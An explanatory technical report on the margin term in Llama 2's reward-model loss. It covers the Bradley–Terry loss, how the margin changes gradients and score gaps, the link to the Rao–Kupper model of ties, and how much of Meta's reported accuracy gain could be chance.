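# The margin term in Llama 2's reward model loss and its removal in Llama 3

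## Reward models, preference pairs and the two Llama reports

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any text, but it often fails to answer a plain question. The qualities people want in an answer are hard to write down as a rule, and RLHF developed to solve this kind of problem, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). People can much more easily say which of two answers is better. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for responses that people tend to prefer. They then use that number in place of human judgement while training the language model.

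Meta described its version of this procedure in two technical reports. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) reports that annotators rated how much better the preferred response was on a four-level scale. The reward model's training loss used these ratings as a margin, a fixed number subtracted from the difference between the two responses' scores. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reported that Meta had removed the margin because the improvements from it diminished as the data grew. Meta continued to collect the ratings even though the loss no longer used them, which leaves open how useful they are and for what purpose.

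### One comparison

Suppose an annotator following the procedure of Touvron and colleagues writes a prompt asking how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. Two different variants of the model then each produce a response. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, so that the two responses would differ. Response A explains light, watering and pruning, while response B only advises a sunny window. The annotator cannot call a tie and chooses A.

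The annotator then rates the strength of that preference. In Llama 2 the four levels were "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". If the annotator picks "better", the comparison consists of a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, and a strength label, which is "better".

Annotators must choose one response even when they see no difference between the responses, and they mark such choices "unsure", the bottom level. At this level, the order of chosen and rejected may reflect a faint preference or something close to a coin toss, and the label does not show which.

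*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a similar procedure with almost the same scale: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". The last level no longer includes "unsure". The two responses again come from different models, which can differ in training data and in strengths such as programming. For some prompts, the annotator also improves the chosen response, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise. Those prompts have three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

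Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of this kind for Llama 2, most from conversations of several turns, so the "prompt" usually included earlier dialogue. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each because the two aims can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request is helpful but unsafe. Meta collected the data in weekly batches. As the chat model improved, its responses became less like those the reward model had trained on. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses, so Meta gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each new round of training.

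Annotators are often asked how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer, but training on the strength ratings is less common. Lambert describes the usual practice as reducing graded ratings to chosen and rejected. One example he gives is early RLHF work at Anthropic, where annotators used an eight-point scale but the reward model learned only from which response they chose.

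### The Bradley–Terry loss

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, with one that produces a single number. The Llama 2 reward models started from chat models so that they would share the chat model's knowledge, while the Llama 3 reward model started from the pretrained model. The new layer's scores are meaningless at the start of training. Training on preference pairs gives them meaning, but this requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

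The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a positive strength p, and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e raised to a score s, and dividing top and bottom by e^(s_A), gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))) = σ(s_A − s_B),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores appears. Adding ten to every score in the dataset would change no prediction, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

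For a preference pair, let Δ be the score gap: the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Under the assumption, the reward model gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of σ(Δ). If the choices are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these values over all the pairs, and the natural aim is to find the reward model that makes this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, as training software expects. Each pair then contributes

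loss = −log σ(Δ),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss. An equivalent form, easier to work out by hand, is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), with the natural logarithm in both.

Return to the basil question, and suppose that the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1. The model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Other gaps give other values:

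| Score gap Δ | Probability of the annotator's choice, σ(Δ) | Loss, −log σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

For a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero. Disagreement among the choices keeps the gaps finite. If a hundred people compared A with B and 73 of them chose A, the total loss over those comparisons would be lowest at a gap of about 1. In a real dataset, the same thing happens across similar pairs. If annotators sometimes prefer a short answer to a thorough one, the reward model cannot score every thorough answer far above every short one. Overfitting can undo this, because a model that has memorised individual pairs can widen each gap separately. Touvron and colleagues trained for one pass over the data after finding that longer training could lead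 to overfitting.

A score gap under Bradley–Terry therefore measures how consistently people would choose one response over the other, not how much better they think it is. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone would choose the one without the mistake, which implies a large gap, but nearly everyone would also call it only slightly better. The two quantities often rise together, since an obviously better answer is also chosen more consistently, but Bradley–Terry doesn't require this.

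The strength label also doesn't appear in −log σ(Δ). At a gap of 1, the loss would still have been 0.313 if the annotator had rated the better basil answer "significantly better" or "slightly better". The margin in Llama 2 made the loss depend on the rating.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy. Developers set aside some preference pairs before training, then measure how often the model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. For Llama 2, Meta set aside 1,000 examples from each batch of annotations for this test.

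Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap. The basil pair counts as correct whether a reward model scores A higher by 0.1 or by 3, though the loss is 0.644 in the first case and 0.049 in the second. A change to the loss can therefore spread the scores much further apart without changing accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set. Where the annotator was unsure, the "correct" order is partly arbitrary and no reward model can reproduce it reliably, so any model will score poorly on a test set full of such pairs. Touvron and colleagues therefore reported accuracy for each strength label as well as the average over all pairs. The labels are useful whatever loss the reward model was trained with, because they separate errors on obvious comparisons from errors on comparisons that people also find hard.

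Touvron and colleagues called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of the chat model. They argued that, everything else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. That condition matters because the next stage of training can use the size of a score as well as its rank.

### From scores to a language model

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use the scores. The language model generates several responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and developers keep the one with the highest score. They then fine-tune the language model on the kept responses, continuing its training with those responses as examples to imitate. For the basil question, the model might generate twenty answers, and developers would discard nineteen. For Llama 3, they typically generated between 10 and 30 responses per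 prompt. For Llama 2, they sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers selected from it.

Rejection sampling keeps only the highest-scoring response, so how far it scores above the others doesn't affect the selection. Doubling every score, for example, would select the same responses.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it uses the scores as numbers. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model so that responses with good scores become more likely. The next responses come from the adjusted model, and the cycle repeats. In Llama 2 the quantity to maximise was, in outline,

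reward = score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The penalty keeps training stable and makes it harder for the language model to drift towards odd responses that score well with the reward model and badly with people. Here the size of the scores does matter. Doubling them shifts the balance against the penalty just as halving β would. Touvron and colleagues rescaled the scores before this step to keep the two terms in proportion, which corrects their overall spread, though a rescaling of that kind cannot undo every change in how the scores are distributed.

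Llama 2-Chat, the dialogue version of Llama 2, went through five rounds of RLHF. Meta used only rejection sampling in the earlier rounds and afterwards applied PPO on top of it.

Llama 3's post-training used rejection sampling, then fine-tuning, then Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model on preference pairs without a reward model's scores. It makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under a frozen reference copy of the model. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form but replaces the score gap with β × (the change in the chosen response's log-probability − the change in the rejected response's log-probability), where each change is measured from the reference copy and β is again a number the developers set.

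The Llama Team also tried PPO, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. Meta therefore used preference pairs in two ways. It trained the reward model on pairs from every round so far and used the model's scores to select responses for fine-tuning. It also used DPO to train the language model directly on annotators' choices, mainly from the most recent batches.

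## How the margin changes what the reward model learns

### The margin loss and its two settings

Touvron and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry loss and subtracted one number inside it. For a preference pair with score gap Δ and strength label r,

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m(r)).

The margin m(r) depends on the label and on nothing else. Meta tried two sets of values:

| Strength label | Small margin | Large margin |
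|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 |

The stated aim of the margin was to teach the reward model to score two responses further apart the more they differ. The score gap then reflects how much better annotators think the chosen response is, as well as how consistently they choose it.

Meta, not the annotators, chose the numbers that stand for the four phrases. Both of its settings space the levels evenly, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" counts as much as the step from "better" to "significantly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies the idea to DPO, makes this choice explicitly. It uses a fixed function that never decreases as preference strength rises, multiplied by a scaling coefficient, and its default values are also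 evenly spaced. Lambert describes taking the number from annotators' scores instead. If they score each response separately from 1 to 5, a pair scored 5 and 2 can take a margin of 3.

For the basil pair, with a gap of 1 and the label "better", the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.313. The small margin of 2/3 raises it to 0.540, and the large margin of 2 raises it to 1.313, the same as the Bradley–Terry loss when the reward model scores the rejected response higher by 1. The margin is used only during training, so the trained reward model scores a response as any other reward model would, without a strength label.

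### A stronger pull that lasts longer

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. How much a pair contributes to a step depends on the slope of its loss at the current gap. The calculations from here on are original to this report and follow from the formula above by calculus.

Write the margin loss as log(1 + e^(m − Δ)). Its derivative with respect to the gap is

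−e^(m − Δ) / (1 + e^(m − Δ)) = −σ(m − Δ).

The minus sign means that a wider gap always lowers the loss. The pair pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with force σ(m − Δ). This force, the pair's pull, takes the following values for the margins that Meta used:

| Score gap Δ | m = 0 | m = 1/3 | m = 2/3 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
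| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A margin of m shifts the loss curve to the right by m, when the loss is plotted against the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. When the two scores are equal, a pair with the largest margin, 3, produces almost twice the gradient of a pair with no margin. The ratio grows as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. At a gap of 3, the gradient is close to zero for a pair with no margin, while a pair with a margin of 3 produces the same gradient as a tied pair with no margin.

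The margin therefore multiplies a pair's pull by a factor that runs from 1, for pairs the reward model ranks badly wrong, up to e^m, for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide gap. That upper limit is about 20 for m = 3 and 2.7 for m = 1. The margin has the least effect on the pairs the model gets most wrong, since those already pull with nearly full force. It mainly affects strongly rated pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The scaled loss, −m log σ(Δ), instead multiplies a pair's pull by the same factor at every gap.

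Each training step averages over a batch of pairs, so the margin also changes how much each label contributes to the step. Suppose a batch holds equal numbers of the four labels under the large margin setting. If every score gap is 0, the "significantly better" pairs supply 31% of the total gradient on the score gaps and the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs supply 16%. If every gap has reached 3, those shares become 53% and 5%. Meta trained for one pass over the data, so the lasting effect comes from training on similar pairs, not from repeating the same one. Late in training, the model may already rank a strongly rated pair correctly because it has trained on similar pairs, but the new pair still moves the scores further apart.

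The pull on the gap only partly determines how the parameters move. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) write the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss as a product of two factors. One is the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), which is the pull at m = 0. The other is the sensitivity of the score gap to the parameters, which grows with the distance between the two responses' representations, the lists of numbers from which the final layer computes the scores. The final layer's gradient is exactly proportional to this distance, so at the same prediction error, a pair whose representations are four times as far apart produces a gradient four times as large in that layer. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal errors, updates still grew with distance.

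A margin changes the first factor but not the second. Xie and colleagues give the example of a correct program paired with a copy that has one critical logical error. People see a clear difference and would presumably give the pair a strong label, but the texts are so similar that their representations almost coincide, and the parameters barely change. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request have much more distant representations, so they produce a large update with or without a margin. The table above therefore shows the force on the gap, but is a poor guide to how much any particular pair changes the model.

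### Many votes on the same pair

The larger gradient from the margin changes how the reward model's scores move during training. An idealised case shows whether it also changes how the trained model ranks responses.

Assume that a very large number of annotators compare response A with response B, and that a share p of them choose A. Assume that training can set the gap for this pair to any value without disturbing any other pair. Assume finally that both choices carry the same margin m, as they would if everyone gave the same strength label. With Δ now standing for A's score minus B's, whichever of them an annotator chose, the average loss is

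L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

The first term comes from the people who chose A and the second from those who chose B. The slope of L is

−p σ(m − Δ) + (1 − p) σ(m + Δ),

and at Δ = 0 this equals (1 − 2p) σ(m). If a majority prefers A, the slope at zero is negative, so the loss is still falling as Δ moves into positive territory. L is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, so its lowest point must lie at a positive gap. If a majority prefers B, the same reasoning puts the lowest point at a negative gap. The best gap therefore has the sign of p − 1/2 whatever the margin is, and the response with more votes gets the higher score.

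The size of the best gap does depend on the margin. Setting the slope to zero gives a quadratic equation in e^Δ, with the solution

e^Δ = [(2p − 1)e^m + √((2p − 1)²e^(2m) + 4p(1 − p))] / (2(1 − p)).

At m = 0 the square root equals 1 and the expression reduces to p/(1 − p), the Bradley–Terry answer. Some values:

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
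| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

The margin stretches the gaps between scores unevenly. With a margin of 3, moving from an even split to a 60% majority opens a gap of 2.32, while moving from 80% to 90% adds about 1, hardly more than without a margin. Small majorities therefore produce large gaps, and the two scores stay close only when the split is nearly even. This is at least consistent with Meta's observation that its reward scores separated into two groups after it added the margin.

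With a margin, the score gap also can't be read as a probability. Under Bradley–Terry, σ(Δ) is the share of people who prefer A. With 80% support and a margin of 3, the gap is 4.10 and σ(4.10) is 0.98, which would suggest that the annotators nearly all agreed. The margin can also change which of two pairs has the wider gap. A pair with 70% support and a margin of 3 has a gap of 3.29, wider than the 2.20 of a pair with 90% support and no margin.

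None of this matters for some uses of a reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any order-preserving transformation of the true reward selects the same best response. That argument holds for rejection sampling but is less convincing for PPO, where the size of the scores matters.

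Under these assumptions, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss already scores the response with more votes higher in every pair. No scoring rule can agree with more of the votes, so adding a margin can at best match its pairwise accuracy. If a margin raises accuracy, as Meta reported for Llama 2, it must be because there are too few votes or because the reward model cannot fit each gap separately.

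### Few votes

Both failures are normal in reward modelling. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model taking part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare a given response with only one other, once. N responses therefore yield about N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. With a single vote, p is 1, and the formula above gives an infinite gap with or without a margin. The scores stay sensible because the reward model predicts them from features that many responses share.

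Strength labels can carry information that a few votes lack. Suppose ten comparisons each pair a thorough response with a brief one. Annotators prefer the thorough response in five and rate it "significantly better". They prefer the brief one in the other five but mark it "negligibly better/unsure". Let Δ be the thorough response's reward minus the brief one's. The standard Bradley–Terry loss sets Δ to 0 because the votes are tied. With the large margin, the gradients cancel where σ(3 − Δ) = σ(Δ), which gives Δ = 1.5 in favour of the thorough response. The small margin gives Δ = 0.5.

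The benefit of the margin depends on whether weak labels mark unreliable choices. If the "unsure" choices were close to coin tosses, the margin helped the reward model learn the right ranking from ten comparisons, where votes alone would have required many more. If they reflected a real but mild preference for brevity, the votes were evenly split, and the margin led the model to learn a ranking that they didn't support.

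On the first reading, the margin's benefit should also fade as comparisons accumulate. The coin tosses split evenly, the real preference emerges in the vote totals, and Bradley–Terry reaches the same ranking without the margin. This is one of several explanations that would fit the diminishing improvements Meta later gave as its reason for dropping the term.

Lambert discusses the margin loss under regularisation, which covers techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The label is an odd fit mathematically, because most regularisers limit the size of a model's outputs or parameters, while a margin pushes scores further apart. On a small dataset, a model can already widen the gap on a pair it has memorised, and a margin makes training keep widening it for longer. The margin might still improve results on new pairs by shifting weight towards cleaner labels, but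 that is closer to weighting the data than to restraining the model.

### When one side feels more strongly

The argument about unlimited votes depends on both choices having the same margin. If the margins differ, the order of the scores can change even when the other two assumptions hold.

Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A and rate it "significantly better", while 60% prefer B and mark the choice "negligibly better/unsure". Under the large setting, the margins are 3 and 0. When the two scores are equal, the labels favoring A contribute a gradient of 0.4 × 0.953 = 0.381 toward scoring A higher, and those favoring B contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.300 in the opposite direction. The scores therefore settle with A ahead by 0.48. The Bradley–Terry loss without a margin would have put B ahead by 0.41.

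In general A scores higher when

p σ(m_A) > (1 − p) σ(m_B),

where m_A and m_B are the margins on the two sides. Each vote counts in proportion to σ(m). Under the large setting a "significantly better" vote is worth 1.91 "unsure" votes, a "better" vote 1.76 and a "slightly better" vote 1.46. Under the small setting the same three labels are worth 1.46, 1.32 and 1.17. The example above comes out the other way with the small margin, although only just: B finishes ahead by 0.03.

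No vote can count more than twice as much as another, because σ(m) lies between 0.5 and 1 when the margin is zero or more. A minority needs at least 34% of the votes to win under the large setting and 41% under the small one, and a minority of less than a third could not win however large the margins were. Raising every margin by the same amount weakens the effect, because σ flattens out. If the four levels had margins of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the strongest vote would count only 1.34 times as much as the weakest.

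So with the margin loss, the scores depend on how strongly annotators prefer an answer as well as how many prefer it, within limits. Whether that is an error depends on what the scores are for. Pairwise accuracy depends only on how many annotators prefer each answer, and on this pair a reward model trained with the large margin agrees with 40% of them, while one trained with Bradley–Terry would agree with 60%. A developer who wants the chatbot's answers to please people as much as possible on average might reasonably prefer A, provided that "significantly better" means about the same thing to different annotators.

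This can also happen to a reward model with limited capacity, even when annotators agree on every pair. For example, a very crude model might register only which response is longer. In 40% of its training pairs, the prompt is a how-to question and annotators find the longer answer significantly better. In the other 60%, the prompt is small talk and they very slightly prefer the shorter answer. The model has to use the same score gap between longer and shorter answers for both kinds of pair, so the arithmetic is the same as before. Trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, it favours short answers, gets every small-talk pair right and every how-to pair wrong, and scores 60% accuracy. Trained with the large margin, it favours long answers, gets only the how-to pairs right and scores 40%.

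Real reward models can distinguish a how-to question from small talk, but they miss finer distinctions. On those, the margin should tilt the result towards the strongly rated pairs at the expense of the weakly rated ones. Meta's measurements with its larger margin show a much milder shift in the same direction. This shift does little harm if the labels on the weakly rated pairs are mostly noise.

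### The missing probability and the Rao–Kupper model of ties

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the margin loss cannot be derived from the likelihood of a choice between two options. For any margin above zero,

σ(Δ − m) + σ(−Δ − m) < 1.

At a gap of 0 and a margin of 1, the two terms sum to 0.54. At a margin of 3, they sum to 0.09, which leaves more than 90% of the probability unassigned.

A model from 1967 has a use for the missing part. The statisticians Rao and Kupper wanted to extend Bradley–Terry to comparisons in which the judge may declare a tie. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough will fail to notice small differences, and they introduced a threshold below which the judge calls a tie. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for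 Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, give the resulting probabilities in terms of the positive strengths λ of the two items and a constant θ greater than 1:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / ((λ_A + θλ_B)(θλ_A + λ_B)).

When we write each strength as e raised to a score, as before, the first line becomes σ(Δ − log θ). This is the Bradley–Terry probability with Δ reduced by log θ, and its negative logarithm is the margin loss with m = log θ. Chen and colleagues, who use the Rao–Kupper model in DPO, obtain a gradient factor of σ(α − Δ) for pairs with a winner, where α is the threshold log θ. This matches the factor in the margin loss's gradient.

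Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses should tie half the time, so they set θ to 3, which corresponds to a margin of 1.10. Meta's margin of 3 corresponds to a θ of about 20, at which two equally good responses would tie 90% of the time.

Rao and Kupper's threshold is a property of the judging process and is the same for every comparison, whatever the outcome, while Meta's margin depends on the label, which is part of what the annotator reports. Rao and Kupper's threshold can also be estimated from data, because raising it makes ties more probable and wins less probable, and the observed number of ties constrains its value. The margin loss has no term for ties, and for any gap between the scores it increases with m. If training could adjust the margins along with the scores, it would shrink every margin to zero, so they have to be set by hand.

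In the version by Chen and colleagues, the tie term also pushes the gap back towards zero for pairs marked as ties. Suppose annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model exactly, with θ = 3 and a true gap of 1. A then wins 47.5% of comparisons, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties. If we discard the ties and apply the margin loss with m = log 3 to the rest, the gap that minimizes the loss is 2.35 instead of 1.

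In Meta's data, comparisons that might have been ties went into the lowest level, which has a margin of zero. The choice in such a pair is effectively random, so these pairs pull the gap in both directions and, on average, towards zero. If the ties in the example enter the loss this way, the best gap falls from 2.35 to 1.27, close to the true value. The "unsure" pairs therefore partly compensate for the missing term, and removing them from training while keeping the margin would widen the gaps between scores further.

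The shifted formula can also be read as a probability. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) treats the two rewards as noisy quantities, each following a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two independent draws then follows a logistic distribution, and σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the chosen response's reward is higher by at least m. On this reading, a strength label means that the chosen response won by at least a given margin, which is larger for stronger labels.

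The margin loss fits the top label but not the middle ones, because an annotator who picks "better" has also declined to pick "significantly better", and the loss doesn't use that second fact. An ordered logit would use both. It places cutpoints along one logistic scale and assigns each level the probability that falls between its two cutpoints. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) identifies the Rao–Kupper model as the simplest symmetric case, with one cutpoint on each side of zero and ties in between. With more cutpoints, the same construction covers all of Meta's levels.

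If the cutpoints for the basil pair are set at Meta's large margins, "better" covers perceived differences between 2 and 3. The ordered-logit loss is then lowest when the two scores are 2.5 apart, and it pushes them back together if the gap is larger. The margin loss for the same label keeps falling as the gap grows, so it still pushes the scores apart at a gap of 5.

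## Meta's ablation in the Llama 2 report

The formulas show how the margin affects the score gaps, but its effect on the reward model's accuracy has to be measured, because it depends on how noisy the weak labels are and how finely the model can tell responses apart. Meta ran an ablation, an experiment that trains the same model with and without one component. Touvron and colleagues compared three versions of the helpfulness reward model, with no margin, the small margin and the large margin, on helpfulness pairs held out from training.

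### The measured gains

The first three rows give pairwise accuracy in percent as Meta reported it. The last two give the change from the model with no margin, in percentage points.

| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
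| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Change with small margin | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change with large margin | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The margin helped most on the "significantly better" pairs. Without it, the reward model misranked 20.9% of these pairs, and the large margin removed about one in thirteen of those errors. Average accuracy across all levels changed by at most half a percentage point. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 58.6% on Meta's helpfulness test when asked which answer was better, about four points below the reward model with no margin. Meta also tried adding a different term to the loss of its safety reward model to teach it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. This raised average accuracy on the safety pairs from 63.7% to 64.5%, and the share of unsafe responses the model identified from 73.0% to 90.4%.

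Touvron and colleagues concluded that the margin helps on more separable pairs, and that a larger margin helps further but makes the model worse on similar responses. The evidence for the worse performance is a 0.2-point fall in accuracy. The small margin improved accuracy even at the weakest preference level, where the margin is zero. If the margin had only traded accuracy on weakly rated pairs for accuracy on strongly rated ones, accuracy at that level should have fallen.

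The strength label makes far more difference to accuracy than the margin does, as Meta's results for its two final reward models show:

| Final reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
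| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model's accuracy falls by 26 points from the strongest preference level to the weakest, where it does little better than guessing. Accuracy falls with each weaker level in every row, including those where a model judges pairs outside its specialty. Meta expected this pattern, because choices between similar responses depend on fine details and on the annotator's taste.

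An average over all pairs is therefore very sensitive to the mix of labels in the test set. If 2% of the test pairs moved from the weakest level to the strongest, the average of the model with no margin would rise by 0.5 points, the same gain as the small margin produced.

The final helpfulness model matches none of the three models in the ablation. Its accuracy equals that of the large-margin model at the top two levels and is 0.4 points higher at the other two. Meta may have used the large margin and changed something else, or the similarity may be a coincidence. The Llama 2 report doesn't state which margin the final model used, or the model size and amount of data used in the ablation. The final model's average is 0.3 points above the large-margin model's, a difference nearly as big as the effect of the margin.

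### How much could be chance

Touvron and colleagues give one accuracy figure for each model and level, with no error bars or repeated runs. The figures could partly reflect chance in the choice of test pairs or in the training runs.

The first depends on the number of test pairs. Meta collected 14 batches of annotations and held out 1,000 examples from each. If those were all helpfulness pairs, the test set had 14,000. If they covered helpfulness and safety together, it may have had about 7,000, or fewer if Meta ran the ablation before the last batches arrived. Meta doesn't report how many pairs had each label. But if the average accuracy of 62.5% is taken over all pairs, at most about a third of them could have been at the top level, even if all the others were at the weakest.

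*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent test items as √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items. For an accuracy of 62.5%, the standard error is 0.41 percentage points with 14,000 pairs and 0.58 with 7,000.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both models rank correctly or both rank wrongly don't favour either model. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each item. When each item is scored right or wrong, the standard error of the average difference is about √(q/n), where n is the number of pairs and q is the share that only one model ranks correctly.

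Meta doesn't report q. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared very many pairs of language models and offers a rule of thumb that the paired difference has about the same standard error as a single accuracy. That would make q about 23% here. Wang expects less noise in controlled comparisons of similar models. Three reward models that differ only in their loss should qualify, so 5% or 10% is a more plausible guess.

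The next table gives the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for these values of q, assuming that a fifth of the test pairs are "significantly better".

| Share on which the models disagree, q | All pairs, n = 14,000 | All pairs, n = 7,000 | Top level, n = 2,800 | Top level, n = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
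| 23% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.28 |

By convention, a difference needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The average gain of 0.5 points meets this threshold only in the most favourable case, with 14,000 pairs and 5% disagreement. The top level's gain of 1.6 points meets it in three of the six cases and nearly meets it in two more.

If the two models disagree on 10% of 14,000 pairs, a gain of 0.5 points means that the small-margin model is right on 735 of those 1,400 pairs and the other model on 665. If each disagreement were settled by a fair coin toss, one model or the other would lead by at least that much about 6% of the time. The loss at the weakest level is much less certain, because if 30% of the pairs are at that level, a fall of 0.2 points is a net loss of about eight pairs out of 4,200.

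The standard errors in the table assume that the test pairs are independent. Miller found that on reading tests where several questions share a passage, accounting for the shared passages can more than triple the standard errors. Meta's comparisons come from dialogues averaging 3.9 turns. If several test pairs came from one dialogue, the standard errors in the table are too small.

Training also adds variation, which a larger test set doesn't reduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge summaries and repeated each run with four random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the new final layer. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had an overall accuracy of 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds. When they split the test pairs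 by annotators' confidence, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The difference between two single runs varies √2 times as much as a single run does, or about 0.6 points overall and 0.4 to 1.3 points within a confidence level. Meta's average gain is no bigger than this variation, and its gain at the top level is one to four times as big. The comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 pairs, far fewer than Meta had collected by the end, and many of their test pairs came from models absent from the training data. Meta's runs may therefore have varied less.

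Both margins raised accuracy at each of the top three levels, but these six gains are less convincing than six independent gains would be, because all are measured against the same run without a margin. If that run scored low by chance, every gain is too large. The better evidence is that the gain was largest at the top level, where the margin is largest and its effect on the score gap should matter most. A small improvement on clearly different responses therefore seems likely. The improvement in average accuracy is less certain, and the data barely support a drop in accuracy on similar responses.

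### Unrated pairs in the training data

Meta also trained its reward models on comparisons that had no rating on its scale. Besides its own 1.4 million comparisons, Meta assembled about 1.5 million from open-source datasets, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It first used these to start training its reward models while it was still collecting its own annotations. It kept them because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder for the chat model to exploit.

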